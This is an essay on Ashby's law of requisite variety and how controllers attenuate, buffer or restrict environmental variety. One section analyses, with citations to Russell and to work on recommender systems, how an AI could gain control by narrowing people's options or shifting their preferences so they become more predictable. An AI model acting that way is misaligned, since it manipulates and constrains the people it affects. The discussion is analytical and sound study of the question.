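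One of Beer's devices was an alert that reaches managers only when a unit's performance departs significantly from what it is capable of. If nobody corrects the problem in time, the alert goes to a higher level. If a hundred workshops each report one of sixteen equally likely levels of output every hour, the managers receive 400 bits an hour. If each workshop instead sends an alert only when something is wrong, which happens 1 per cent of the time, the managers receive about 8 bits.

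An attenuator like the alert does not shrink the environment, because output in the workshops varies as much as before and the managers just know less about it. The arrangement works only if foremen deal with the ordinary variation or the company can tolerate it. In the budget, the alert moves the responses to other people. A company that makes one product instead of sixteen also attenuates variety, but it does so by lowering V(D), since the variation no longer arises and nobody has to deal with it.

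Chin and colleagues describe an amplifier in which a delivery company promises its drivers a bonus for reaching a target. The company sends every driver the same short message, which changes thousands of small decisions on the road. As with Ashby's crane driver, most of the effort comes from elsewhere, in this case from the delivery drivers. The bonus is also an attenuator because it makes the drivers' behaviour less varied, since fewer of them will take a long lunch.

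Beer's scheme covers environments with too little variety as well as too much. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014), which credits Beer with applying the law to organisations, adds that the environment sometimes has too little variety, and that controllers should then try to increase it instead of matching it. The budget gives no reason to do this, because under it a lower V(D) is always easier to deal with.

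### The case for simplifying the surroundings

Ashby's law does not require V(D), the variety of inputs from the environment, to stay the same. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) defines the law for a given variety of inputs, and states that the minimum variety of outcomes then falls only if the variety of the regulator's output rises. Reducing the variety of inputs can therefore lower the minimum without any change to the regulator. Supporters of shrinking the environment conclude that a weak regulator in a simple environment can do as well as a strong one in a complicated environment.

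Fixed rules are a good example of shrinking the environment. When two drivers meet on a narrow road with no convention about sides, each needs 1 bit of information to know which way the other will go. A country that decides everyone will drive on the left makes one 1-bit choice and removes that uncertainty from millions of meetings. Lawmakers can make this choice without knowing when or where any two cars will meet.

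Standard parts work the same way. A mechanic whose customers' machines use eight bolt sizes needs eight spanners and has to tell the sizes apart. If the manufacturers settle on one size, the mechanic needs one spanner and never has to measure. Chin and colleagues mention a storage company with plenty of space that cannot rearrange its shelves for unusually shaped boxes. The company could buy adjustable shelves, which would add responses, or accept only standard boxes.

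A barrier's main advantage over forecasting is that it reduces the need for information as well as for responses. A farmer with a perfect forecast of where the sheep will wander still has to walk there to stop them. A fence makes both the forecast and the walking unnecessary because it blocks every route across it, including routes that no sheep has yet tried.

Ashby's example of a search shows how efficient it is to rule out whole classes of possibilities at once. He imagined looking for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. Testing a million atoms a second would take so many centuries that the number would not fit across his page. Asking which half of the universe contains the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, takes about 243 questions, or just over four minutes at one question a second. A fence or a rule can also exclude many possibilities at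 once, if they have something in common.

Ashby also stressed how much regulation depends on the world's parts being mostly independent. He called such a system reducible. A machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values, has about 10⁷⁰ possible settings. If every input affects every part, a designer may have to try settings of the whole machine. If each input affects only its own part, the designer can set the parts one at a time, in at most 50 × 25 = 1,250 trials. Ashby asked readers to imagine a room in which turning a page might change the lights, move the table and alter the speed of the clock. He thought regulation in a wholly irreducible world would be so difficult that no organised life could persist.

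This suggests another way to simplify the environment, by cutting the connections between its parts. A ship with watertight compartments can leak in as many places as one without them, but the crew can deal with each leak separately. Separating the parts does not reduce the total variety, so the fifty parts of Ashby's machine still need 232 bits of selection in total. It does reduce the work of finding the right responses, which the law does not take into account.

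A controller can also pass disturbances on to somebody else. A bus company that signs a fixed-price fuel contract no longer has to respond to changes in the market, and the effect on its budget is the same as if the price had stopped varying. The price still varies, but the supplier now has to cope with it and may be better equipped to do so.

### An AI that restricts what it cannot forecast

An advanced AI that could not predict what people would do might still be able to limit what they could do. People sometimes take comfort in the thought that human behaviour and markets are too complicated for any machine to predict, but this would not make them impossible to control, because prediction is only one way to meet the requirement of Ashby's law. Chin and colleagues allow for this when they write that AI can affect control by changing the variety of the system or the variety of its environment.

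Suppose that 1,000 people each choose independently among sixteen equally likely ways to spend an evening, and that any difference in their choices could upset some plan. Their choices have 4,000 bits of variety. A controller with perfect forecasts would know all 4,000 bits but still need enough responses to deal with them. A controller that closed fourteen of the sixteen options would face only 1,000 bits, and closing fifteen would leave none. It could do this without knowing anyone's preferences. Few real plans depend on how everyone spends the evening, so a real controller would need to restrict far less.

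In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell defines power, for an AI with a fixed objective, as the ability to achieve its objectives "regardless of the objectives and actions of others". He warns that machines may take pre-emptive steps to ensure they achieve the objective people have given them. In terms of the budget, other people's actions are among the machine's disturbances. A machine could become powerful in Russell's sense by having a response to everything people might do, or by limiting what they can do. Both would satisfy his definition, but only the first would require the machine to have great variety.

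Russell has made a more specific claim, close to the idea of shrinking, about the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. In a passage from *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum question *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, he says that an algorithm designed to get as many clicks as possible does best by changing users' preferences so that they become more predictable. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. The poster called the claim "pretty bold and surprising" and asked for evidence.

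The algorithm would get more clicks from a more predictable user. If a user is equally likely to want any of eight kinds of item, the algorithm's best guess is right one time in eight. If the user comes to want one kind half the time, the best guess is right half the time, so the algorithm gets four times as many clicks without a better model of the user.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues argue that the incentive to change users' preferences comes from training over long horizons. An algorithm rewarded only for the next click has to take the user's tastes as they are, but one rewarded for a year of clicks can gain by showing something today that changes what the user will want later. They propose that designers estimate such shifts before deployment and penalise the ones they consider manipulative.

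They describe the shift as making users "easier to satisfy", which differs from making them more predictable. A user who always wants cookery videos is predictable, so H(D) is low. A user who will click on anything may have no settled preference to predict, but nearly every item the algorithm shows has the same result. This is buffering, and it raises K. Either change reduces how much information the algorithm needs.

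Franklin (2022), in slides on AI and human preferences, wrote that these changes are often unintended but favour the systems' owners, mainly by making users more predictable. An optimiser can therefore simplify its environment without planning to, just as Conant and Ashby thought that a regulator could become a model without its designer intending it. Russell's argument is about clicks and objectives, and reading it as a case of Ashby's law is a further inference. It assumes only that a user's tastes are among the things an algorithm has to cope with and can also affect. Whether recommenders have made people more predictable is an empirical question.

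### The case that the limit remains

Opponents can start from Ashby's own statement that making a machine with desired properties is an act of regulation. Fitting a lid, writing a rule or standardising a bolt also means getting one arrangement and avoiding others, so it needs responses and information of its own, and the law applies to whoever does it. On this view, shrinking the environment moves the work of regulation to an earlier stage and to another regulator, as the fuel contract moves it to the supplier. Manufacturers have to settle their differences before they can agree on one bolt, and that negotiation may be far more complicated than owning eight spanners.

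The force of this objection depends on whether the barrier needs policing. If the owner of the water bath bans cold objects and posts a guard at the door, and 100 people arrive each day, the guard must make 36,500 yes-or-no decisions a year. That is as many as the temperature corrections in Ashby's example, so the ban doesn't reduce the number of choices. A locked lid needs no decisions after the initial choice to install it, and Ashby's arithmetic suggests that this choice can be very small next to a benefit that is repeated many times. The objection shows that shrinking the environment always takes some selection, but it doesn't establish that it takes much. Examples cannot settle the formal question of whether any removal of variety must use some minimum amount of information.

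Disturbances that adapt are a greater difficulty. Ashby's amplification depends on repetition, and weather repeats whatever anyone builds to keep it out, but people look for gaps. Chin and colleagues mention the Maginot Line, which France built before the Second World War. Its fortifications were technically sophisticated and would have worked as designed where they stood, but they removed only one class of attack, and the German army went through Belgium instead.

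Restricting the environment can also create new disturbances. Chin and colleagues make this point about interventions meant to secure control, and give the hypothetical case of a government whose AI system for watching a border starts making too many errors. The government sends a battle-ready force to the border while engineers repair the system. The neighbouring state takes this for aggression, and the two slide towards a war that neither wanted. The original problem was modest and could have been fixed. By sending troops, the government reduced the number of undetected crossings but added a foreign army's reactions to the disturbances it had to control.

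An AI that restricts people because it cannot predict them needs to know how they will react to the restrictions, which by assumption it cannot predict either. Supporters of shrinking can reply that a tight enough restriction makes the reaction irrelevant, since a prisoner in a cell can do little, whatever he plans. The reply is sound for a cell, where the walls limit every action the prisoner could take. It is weaker for a market or a country, where the controller can close only some options and people may combine the rest in ways that nobody has listed. The Principia Cybernetica Web takes the variety of possible perturbations to be unlimited, and advises maximising a system's internal variety to prepare for unforeseen ones, which restriction alone does not do.

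A regulator that relies on a barrier may also have too few responses to cope if the barrier fails. In the worked example, suppose the designer kept the eight responses and cut the disturbances from 20 bits to 18. If the barrier then fails, all 20 bits return and the minimum variety of outcomes rises from 3 bits to 5. There are then at least 32 outcomes, of which only eight are acceptable. A designer who had put the same effort into adding responses would have 32 of them and would not depend on a barrier.

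The last objection is that the suppressed variety was useful. Ashby's animals, with their sensitive skins and curious minds, depend on the variety they take in, so removing variety from their surroundings may remove signals along with threats. For example, an authority might fix the price of bread by law because it finds the price too variable. If the price used to move among eight equally likely levels according to how scarce bread was, each day's price gave the authority 3 bits of information about scarcity, and the fixed price gives none. The scarcity continues and will show up as queues and empty shelves, which the authority may be less able to measure.

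Supporters can answer that a controller does not need information about disturbances that no longer occur. This is right when a signal has only one use, but a signal may carry information about several things, as the price of bread does about harvests, transport and wages. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that uses data from its timetable app to decide which routes to cut, though elderly people may be severely under-represented among the app's users. Once the company cuts a route, its former passengers no longer appear in any passenger count, so the company cannot see the mistake in later figures. They also note that a democracy may need fairly frequent elections to correct itself. Elections disturb a government's plans, and a government without them would have fewer disturbances to deal with but less chance of finding out what it had got wrong.

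This argument is strongest when the controller's goal is to serve the people it restricts. An AI with a fixed objective unrelated to their wishes would lose nothing it needed by narrowing their choices. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, and that would be more deferential for that reason. Franklin's slides discuss inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from their behaviour. If a system has already narrowed that behaviour to make its goal easier to reach, it will learn the preferences it left people with, which may be far from the ones they had. Its model of what they want would then be less reliable.

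### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides can accept the inequality, since they are arguing about the numbers that go into it, and much of the dispute is about what must be counted. If the goal is narrow and the surroundings absorb nearly every disturbance, a controller may need to remove only a few differences, and a fence or a rule may be enough. But if the reactions of people on the other side of the fence count as disturbances, putting up the fence may increase the total. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) notes that Ashby's law depends heavily on how disturbances are counted, and calls this the key assumption that must hold before anyone applies the law to the real world.

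The examples also differ on whether a controller can remove variety without information about it. The lid and the driving rule suggest that it can, because nobody had to predict a particular draught or a particular meeting of cars. The guard at the door suggests that it cannot, or at least that someone must distinguish permitted events from forbidden ones for as long as the restriction lasts.

The remaining disagreement is about what happened where people tried shrinking the environment. Supporters expect that standardising and restricting the surroundings made them easier to control, and that this lasted. Opponents expect that the variety came back in another form, or that the controllers needed the information they had suppressed.

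## Which differences in the environment have to be counted

Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby’s law of requisite variety*, points out that a thermostat is concerned with only two states of the room, above the set temperature and below it, because it can only switch the heater on or off. The number of degrees marked on its dial, which would be higher in Fahrenheit than in Celsius for the same range, is not the variety it faces. Two controllers may also count different things in the same place. One person who looks after a lake may be interested only in the water level, while another who wants to keep the populations of several species in balance has far more to watch.

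Berrisford also imagines a government that records every citizen as rich or poor and as communist or capitalist, which gives four possible states. The government acts only when somebody becomes a rich communist, so it needs to distinguish only two states, rich communist and everything else. Recording the other differences adds work without adding control.

*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) states the law so that the environment consists only of the states to which a system has to respond differently. Two states that do not need different responses count as one. In Ashby's table with five rows, two moves can hold the outcome at *a* against all five disturbances, so D has two states (1 bit) instead of five (2.32 bits). The requirement that an AI agent's variety match that of its environment also holds under this convention, but it is false if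 the environment includes differences that do not affect the task.

States do not always fall into clear groups, however. In the three-state example used to explain the 1970 theorem, state 1 needs response a, state 2 needs b and state 3 accepts either, so state 3 could be grouped with 1 or with 2. A general rule would be to find the smallest number of responses that can deal with every state. A perfect regulator then needs at least that many responses by definition. Finding the number is the hard part, and people can disagree about it.

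A controller does not always need a huge number of responses to handle a huge number of states. *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* (Fischer, 2018) examines Ranulph Glanville's claim that strict control of even modest systems exceeds the computational limits of the planet. A panel of 300 lamps, each on or off, has about 10⁹⁰ states, which no computer could list. But if each lamp has its own switch and the aim is to keep them all lit, 300 separate on-off responses are enough. The controller would need something like the full list only if the right position of each switch depended, in no regular way, on the state of every other lamp.

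### Redrawing the boundaries

Ashby let the designer decide what belongs to the disturbance (D), the table and the outcome, and revise those choices if the first attempt did not fit. He counted a machine's starting state, like noise, as part of D. If a water bath may be either cool or warm when one of three disturbances arrives, D has six states, unless the owner can bring the bath to a standard temperature first.

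Ashby's railway signalman in a fog cannot standardise anything. He knows that the fog has arrived but not where the trains are, so their positions add to the variety he faces.

The choice of outcome matters as much. Anyone who measured how far Ashby's searchlight swings, instead of the angle between its beam and the aircraft, would conclude that it was regulating badly.

Ashby thought that in very large systems the boundary between D and the table is often arbitrary, because the world consists of loosely connected subsystems, like the cattle in a herd. Much of what disturbs one animal comes from the others, which a different observer might include in the system. He thought the choice of boundary need not affect the conclusions significantly. This is reasonable if the observer keeps every source of variety on one side or the other, since moving a source across the boundary does not remove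 it.

Ashby also argued that large systems are hard to regulate not because of their size itself, but because they tend to bring more disturbances, since each part may start in an unknown state and receive disturbances of its own. A large system whose parts all did the same thing would be no harder to regulate than a small one. When there are too many disturbances for a regulator's fixed capacity, the regulator has to choose which ones to control. An ecologist, for example, might control virus infections and neglect bacterial ones.

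### Constraint and repetition

Ashby used "constraint" for any relation that makes the variety of a set smaller than it might have been. British traffic lights have three lamps, which could show eight combinations, but they show only four, so their variety is 2 bits instead of 3. Every law of nature is a constraint in this sense. Newton's laws, for example, rule out most of the planetary movements that someone could write down.

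Suppose a farmer has ten fields, each either wet or dry. If the fields varied independently, they would have 1,024 possible states, or 10 bits of variety. If the same rain falls on all of them, they have two states, or 1 bit, and a farmer who could never have coped with the first situation may cope easily with the second. Ashby wrote that when a regulator's capacity is fixed and other methods are not possible, "the discovery of a constraint is the would-be regulator's only hope". Discovering that the fields vary together corrects an estimate of variety that was too high, and leaves the fields themselves unchanged. The constraint also has to last, because a farmer who relies on it and checks only one field will not notice when a drain breaks in another.

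Most disturbances also repeat. Ashby gave the cough reflex and the coastal lifeboat as examples of regulators that meet the same disturbance many times. He had difficulty finding an exception, and settled on an observatory preparing for a supernova that its director will probably see only once. In his main example, a water bath is disturbed by a cold draught, sunshine or a cold object, perhaps 400 times over a long period. The whole sequence of disturbances can take 3⁴⁰⁰ forms, or 634 bits, and the sequence of responses needs at least as much variety to correct them all. But a machine with three fixed responses, one for each kind of disturbance, will produce the right sequence in every case. Repetition therefore reduces the number of different responses the regulator needs to three, although the total number of bits passing through it stays the same.

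Ashby added that success over a year needs its own definition. One win in three is a good result for someone with lottery tickets, but one acquittal in three is a bad one for someone tried for murder. A water bath that fails once in 400 times is excellent for most purposes, but not if a single failure kills the culture inside it.

### A bacterium with two actions

Heylighen's *Principles of Systems and Cybernetics* gives the fullest version of the Principia Cybernetica Web's objection about the bacterium. The bacterium mostly keeps its course when the concentration of food rises, and changes course at random when food falls or poison increases. Heylighen attributes the fall in variety to a general tendency of unstable arrangements to give way to stable ones, and concludes that the maxim "only variety can destroy variety" is wrong.

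He is right about the maxim, and Ashby's own book supports him. Ashby wrote there that a machine that reaches the same resting state from many starting points shows a simple form of regulation. A marble does this when it rolls to the bottom of a bowl, though it has no responses.

The bacterium is consistent with the inequality. If all that matters is whether conditions are improving, its environment has only two states that need different responses, and its two actions match them. Heylighen describes it in almost these terms, mapping favourable situations to one action and unfavourable ones to the other. Suppose an observer instead distinguishes 1,024 situations, or 10 bits, half of them favourable. If each action works in all 512 situations of its kind, buffering is 9 bits and the two actions supply the remaining bit, so the law allows perfect regulation under either count.

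Two actions is also too low a count for a bacterium that acts repeatedly. If it chooses a hundred times between turning and going straight, it can follow any of 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, and information about its surroundings guides each choice. A long search with a small repertoire can thus replace a single choice from a large one, though the bacterium may swim through poison during the search. A small repertoire also has an advantage, because more variety makes it harder to select the right action, as Heylighen and Joslyn (1993) point out in *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*.

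### Whether buffering makes the law fit anything

This defence fails if K is just whatever number makes the formula hold. That can easily happen in the entropy form of the law, because K depends on what the regulator did. If K is calculated from a record of successful regulation, the formula will agree with that record, and the same would be true of any other record used to calculate K.

In the table form of the law, K is log k. An engineer can find k before building a regulator by trying every response against every disturbance and counting repeated outcomes in each column. Once k is known, the law sets a minimum number of outcomes. With 64 disturbances, four responses and a k of 4, for example, no rule for choosing responses can leave fewer than four outcomes.

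The easier method of holding the regulator still and measuring how much variety disappears can give the wrong K. In the five-row table, K is 2 bits, but a constant α removes only 0.74 bits. If K were 0.74 bits, a regulator with two moves would have to leave at least two outcomes, but a regulator that uses γ and β leaves only one.

Buffering therefore answers the objection about the bacterium, but only for someone who has measured the table.

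### Matching disturbances at each scale

Even a correct count of variety can mislead. When the same rain falls on all of the farmer's fields, they have less variety, but they may need work in ten places at once. According to *Special Operations Forces* (2016), requisite variety alone cannot account for how an organism regulates itself among forces of many sizes, because scale also matters.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam treat a system as a set of equal parts and pair each part with the conditions it has to respond to. The system matches its environment if knowing the state of each part is enough to know the conditions paired with it. For example, thermostats in two rooms must be able to differ if the rooms' needs differ, and must agree if the rooms always need heat together.

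One way to measure variety at each scale is to cut the system into pieces, one cut at a time. At scale 1, the measure is the entropy of the whole system. At scale 2, it is the mutual information between the two pieces made by the first cut. Each further scale cuts one existing piece in two and measures the mutual information between its new parts. Information that many parts share is therefore counted again at larger scales, while information that only one part has is counted only at scale 1.

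Their theorem is that a system which matches its environment has at least as much variety as the environment at every scale, provided that both are divided into parts in the same way. At scale 1, this is Ashby's law for a system that must respond differently to every state of the environment. At larger scales, it holds because each part of the system determines the corresponding part of the environment, so two parts of the environment cannot share more information than the two parts of the system that determine them.

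Suppose ten people stand along a quay, each facing a small boat. Each boat is equally likely to drift left or right, independently of the others, and the person facing it has to push the other way. The boats have 10 bits of variety at scale 1 and none at larger scales. If each person responds to their own boat, the people have the same variety as the boats at each scale, so they can keep every boat in place.

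If the boats are replaced by one barge that drifts left or right and stops only if all ten people push together, it has 1 bit of variety, a tenth of what the people have. But because everyone needs to push the same way, this 1 bit appears at every scale from 1 to 10. If the people choose their directions independently, they have no variety at scale 2 or above and cannot match the barge. All ten would push the right way about one time in 1,024.

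The table gives the bits at each scale for three ways of organising the ten people. For the two teams, the cuts keep members of both teams in every piece for as long as possible.

| How the ten people act | Scale 1 | Each of scales 2–5 | Each of scales 6–10 | What they can match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 0 | 0 | ten boats |
| In two teams of five | 2 | 2 | 0 | two barges that need five people each |
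| All together | 1 | 1 | 1 | one barge that needs ten people |

Each row adds up to 10 bits across the ten scales. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove a general "sum rule" that the total across all scales equals the sum of the entropies of the separate parts. Ten people with 1 bit each can therefore gain variety at large scales only by giving it up at small ones. If a coin toss each day decided between the boats and the barge, the required pushes would have about 6.5 bits at scale 1 and 3.5 bits spread over the larger scales. A group that always acted independently or always acted together could not match this, but a group that switched between the two could.

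The pushes have to be coordinated, but this does not always take a leader. If all ten people can see the barge drifting, they will push the same way without consulting each other. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam make a similar point about two unconnected thermostats in rooms that happen to get cold at the same time. The group needs a leader, or some other way to share information, when each person sees too little to know which way the barge is moving.

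The theorem has also been applied to government, to argue that a single national education policy cannot suit towns with different needs, while separate town policies cannot deal with a corporation that operates in all of them. Like Ashby's law, the theorem can only prove that a match between a system and its environment is impossible, since a system with enough variety at every scale may still respond in the wrong way.

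### What an experiment can test

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's concept "a limited tautology". He argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may miss options when they design controllers. Calling it a tautology is fair, since the inequality follows from its conditions. The rest is a good criticism of the version without K, because a designer who believes that only more responses can help will not think of insulating the water bath. The criticism does not apply to a designer who includes K.

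Some studies that sound like tests of the law apply it instead. Lowe and Tinker (1976), in *The Architecture of Requisite Variety*, used cybernetics to organise existing work on management control into what they called an empirical model, then turned the model into things to observe, with instruments for measuring them. De Raadt published an empirical study of the law in 1987, and in *Cybernetic Filters and Management Information Systems* (1992) he used the law as a premise to determine the response time in a design for filtering managers' information. He expected the filters to block noise and to send each disturbance to the level of management best able to deal with it. A trial could show whether they do, but if they failed, the fault would lie in the design or its measurements rather than in the law.

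The same applies to Beer's viable system model, a scheme for organising companies so that they can survive. Achterbergh and Vriens, in *Beer and De Sitter*, list Ashby's law among the model's foundations, along with attenuation, amplification and recursion. If companies that followed the model did better than others, this would be evidence for the model as a whole but not for the law, which would be equally true if they did worse.

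An experiment can test the numbers that somebody puts into the law. An engineer might count 64 disturbances and four responses, find a k of 4, and predict at least four outcomes. If the regulator then produces only two, the mistake must be in the engineer's table, because the law is a theorem. Perhaps some disturbances never occur, or the regulator has a response that nobody listed.

Experiments can also test whether a lack of variety explains a particular failure. An experimenter could give the regulator more responses or better information and keep everything else the same. If the outcomes do not improve, the problem probably lies elsewhere, such as in how the regulator chose among the responses it already had.

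### Narrow and broad goals

How much variety an AI needs for control therefore depends largely on its goal, not just on the complexity of the world. A goal is narrow if it concerns few features of the world, however precisely it specifies them. Suppose a building has 200 independent yes-or-no conditions, such as whether each door is locked. An AI that only has to keep one room at 20 °C may need to distinguish "too cold", "too warm" and "all right", which is about 1.6 bits of variety. An AI that has to keep all 200 conditions as the owner wants them, each with its own correction, has to handle 200 bits.

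A narrow goal reduces the required variety less if the AI must never fail. An AI that has to keep one computer running has a single acceptable outcome, but power cuts, burst pipes and technicians with orders to switch it off may each need a different response. Suppose that one routine event makes up 99 per cent of disturbances, that 1,000 equally likely rare events make up the rest, and that each event needs its own response. The entropy is about 0.18 bits per event, and an AI with only the routine response would succeed 99 per cent of the time. An AI that must always succeed needs all 1,001 responses, or about 10 bits.

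Broadening a goal never reduces the number of responses that perfect regulation requires. Two states can share a response only if it gives an acceptable result in both, and each added aim makes that harder. Broad goals are also more likely to involve several scales. An AI that ran a country's schools and trade would need different responses in different towns for schools and a single national response for trade. Many copies of one system that always acted alike would therefore have too little variety at small scales.

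An AI with a broad goal could still benefit from constraint. If ten underlying conditions determined all 200 conditions in the building, the AI would face 10 bits instead of 200. But it would have to discover this constraint, and the building might not have one. It also could not safely ignore most differences, as the thermostat does, because many of them would matter to its goal.

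## Whether variety can be removed without information about it

A lid protects a water bath from draughts without any information about which draught is coming, but a guard at a door has to look at every visitor. A theorem by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd explains this difference and measures it in bits. They announced it in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), then stated it more exactly and gave a second proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004).

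### What feedback can add

The regulator in the theorem acts once. Let S be the state of the system before the regulator acts, R the regulator's response, and E the state afterwards. Each response is a rule that takes each state S to a state E. Suppose a ball lies in one of two boxes. Swapping the boxes is a one-to-one rule, which does not change an observer's uncertainty about where the ball is. Tipping both boxes into a third is a many-to-one rule, which removes the uncertainty. A rule can also work partly by chance, which can add uncertainty.

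An open-loop regulator acts without information about the state, so I(S;R) is zero. Let O be the largest fall in entropy that any single response could produce in this way. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

H(S) − H(E) ≤ O + I(S;R)

The left-hand side is the entropy that the regulator removes. A regulator with feedback can therefore remove at most as much entropy as the best open-loop action, plus one bit for each bit of information it has about the state.

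The proof treats a regulator with a sensor as a collection of regulators without one, one for each response. Once the regulator has chosen response r, only the states that could have led to r remain possible, and it applies that response to all of them. It therefore acts as an open-loop regulator facing a smaller set of states, so H(E|r) ≥ H(S|r) − O. Averaging over the responses gives H(E|R) ≥ H(S|R) − O. Uncertainty about the outcome is at least as large when the response is unknown, so H(E) ≥ H(E|R) ≥ H(S|R) − O. Subtracting H(E) and H(S|R) − O from H(S) gives the theorem, because H(S) − H(S|R) is the mutual information.

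O must be the maximum over every possible starting distribution, including those the regulator never encounters before it observes the state. The following table, with four equally likely states and two responses, shows why.

| State before | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

Without a sensor, either response leaves one state with probability 1/2 and two with probability 1/4, which removes 0.5 of the original 2 bits. A sensor that only distinguishes states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4 supplies 1 bit. With it, the regulator chooses A or B as needed and always ends in state 1. This removes all 2 bits, more than the 0.5 removed without the sensor plus the 1 it supplies. The theorem still holds because A can remove a full bit from a system already known to be in state 1 or 2, so O is 1 and the bound is 2. In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd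 had defined O only as the maximum decrease by open-loop control, which a reader could take to mean 0.5.

These steps match Ashby's entropy proof, with O in place of the buffering term K. Unlike K, O depends only on the available responses. If those responses involve no chance, O equals log₂ k, the buffering in the table form of the law.

The theorem covers a single action in a system with a finite number of states and, like the 1970 theorem, concerns only entropy. Cao and Feito (2012) explain in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* that when a controller acts again before the effect of its last action has faded, only new information lowers the entropy further. For the draught that has a 1 per cent chance of starting or stopping each minute, every reading after the first gives only 0.081 bits of new information.

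### Two actuators and one random bit

Suppose a lamp in another room is equally likely to be on or off, which is 1 bit of entropy, and somebody wants it off. They have a button that toggles it. If they can't see the lamp, it stays equally likely to be on or off whether or not they press the button. Pressing at random does no better, and Touchette and Lloyd proved that an open-loop regulator never gains by choosing its actions at random. If the person can see the lamp through a window, they can press the button only when the lamp is on, and it will always end up off.

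The other control is a master switch that turns the lamp off if it is on and otherwise does nothing, so it needs no window. Touchette and Lloyd made the same observation about a rule that sends both 0 and 1 to 0.

| Control | Information about the lamp | O | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-button | none | 0 | 0 |
| Push-button | a reading that is right 90% of the time | 0 | 0.53 bits |
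| Push-button | a perfect reading | 0 | 1 bit |
| Master switch | none | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A regulator can therefore remove some variety without information about it if a many-to-one action is available. If every available action is one-to-one, removing each bit of variety requires at least one bit of information. The lid is like the master switch, while the guard must sort visitors and so is like the push-button.

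The push-button reaches its bound in the table because the lamp is equally likely to be on or off. If the lamp is on only 20 per cent of the time, the 90 per cent sensor supplies 0.36 bits, but acting on its readings removes only 0.25. If the lamp is on 5 per cent of the time, acting on the readings raises the entropy from 0.29 bits to 0.47, because the lamp ends up on whenever the sensor is wrong, which is 10 per cent of the time. Most "on" readings are then false alarms, so a person would do better to ignore the sensor.

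An observer can also use the theorem to learn about a regulator from its results. Two online explanations, *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* and *Proof Explained*, use it this way, calling open-loop policies "blind" and closed-loop policies "sighted". Suppose a regulator reduces the entropy of its surroundings from 3 bits to 0.5, and the best blind action could have removed only 1 bit. The regulator's responses must then carry at least 1.5 bits of information about the initial state. This is a better guarantee than the 1970 theorem offers, because a regulator that always does the same thing carries no information about the state and could not achieve this reduction. But "model" here means only that responses and states are correlated, and the observer has to know O.

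The test also shows that strong control reveals little about a controller that can restrict its surroundings. The AI that closed fifteen of people's sixteen options for an evening could do so without knowing what anyone would choose, so its success would not be evidence that it could predict their choices.

### Where the difference goes

Turning off the lamp blind removes the difference between "on" and "off" from the lamp but not from the world as a whole. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit, by putting a memory into a standard state whatever it held before, must release at least

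Q = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. At 300 K this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The underlying reason is that the basic laws of motion are one-to-one. Two histories that end with the memory in the same state must differ somewhere else, and the difference goes into the surroundings as heat.

Variety can be removed from a gas with or without information about its molecules. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being, does it by opening and shutting a small door between the two halves of a container as molecules approach. *Do-Divergence*, an online post about a related theorem, considers a demon that has to sort n molecules, each with a state that takes one bit to describe. The mutual information between the demon's actions and its observations must be at least n bits. A piston could push the whole gas into one half of the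 container without anyone observing the molecules. If the piston moves slowly and the temperature stays constant, this takes kT ln 2 of work per molecule, all of which leaves the gas as heat.

The demon still has to use energy if it looks first, because it has to store what it saw. Cao and Feito credit Charles Bennett with the point that a controller working in cycles must erase its memory after each one, and that the erasure takes energy. They add that the energy needed depends on how far the record can be compressed. If the lamp is on one evening in a hundred, 1,000 evenings of readings contain about 81 bits, and erasing them need take no more than about 81 kT ln 2 of energy.

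This minimum is far too small for a designer of lids or laws to notice. Lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule, which is enough to erase more than 10²⁰ bits at the minimum. Computers use roughly a billion times the minimum, according to the review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025). Some of the excess comes from speed. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) gives a formula for simple memories in which the extra heat is inversely proportional to the time the erasure takes.

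Working slowly does not always close the gap either. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) measured ordinary memory cells and found that they stayed above the limit even when erasure took effectively unlimited time, because they did not start in equilibrium. The practical constraint is the cost of the memory cell, the sensor or the wall.

The review also lists objections to Landauer's principle, including that engineers could in principle carry out many-to-one operations with no net production of entropy. This dispute matters little for regulation, because Touchette and Lloyd's theorem does not rest on thermodynamics and a minimum lower than Landauer's would constrain regulators even less often. The physical argument is useful here mainly because it shows that whether variety can be removed without information depends on which system one chooses to regulate.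 It can be removed from the lamp this way, but not from the lamp together with every atom in the room.

### Slowing the growth of errors

An action can save information without merging any states. Many systems magnify small errors, such as a broom balanced upright on a hand, which leans further the longer nobody corrects it. A simple description of such a system is

next error = a × present error + new disturbance − correction

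where a is the factor by which an error grows in one step. Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, studied how low the flow of information to the controller can fall before no method of coding and control can stabilise such a system. For the equation above, the answer is that the controller needs more than log₂ a bits per step on average, whenever a is greater than 1.

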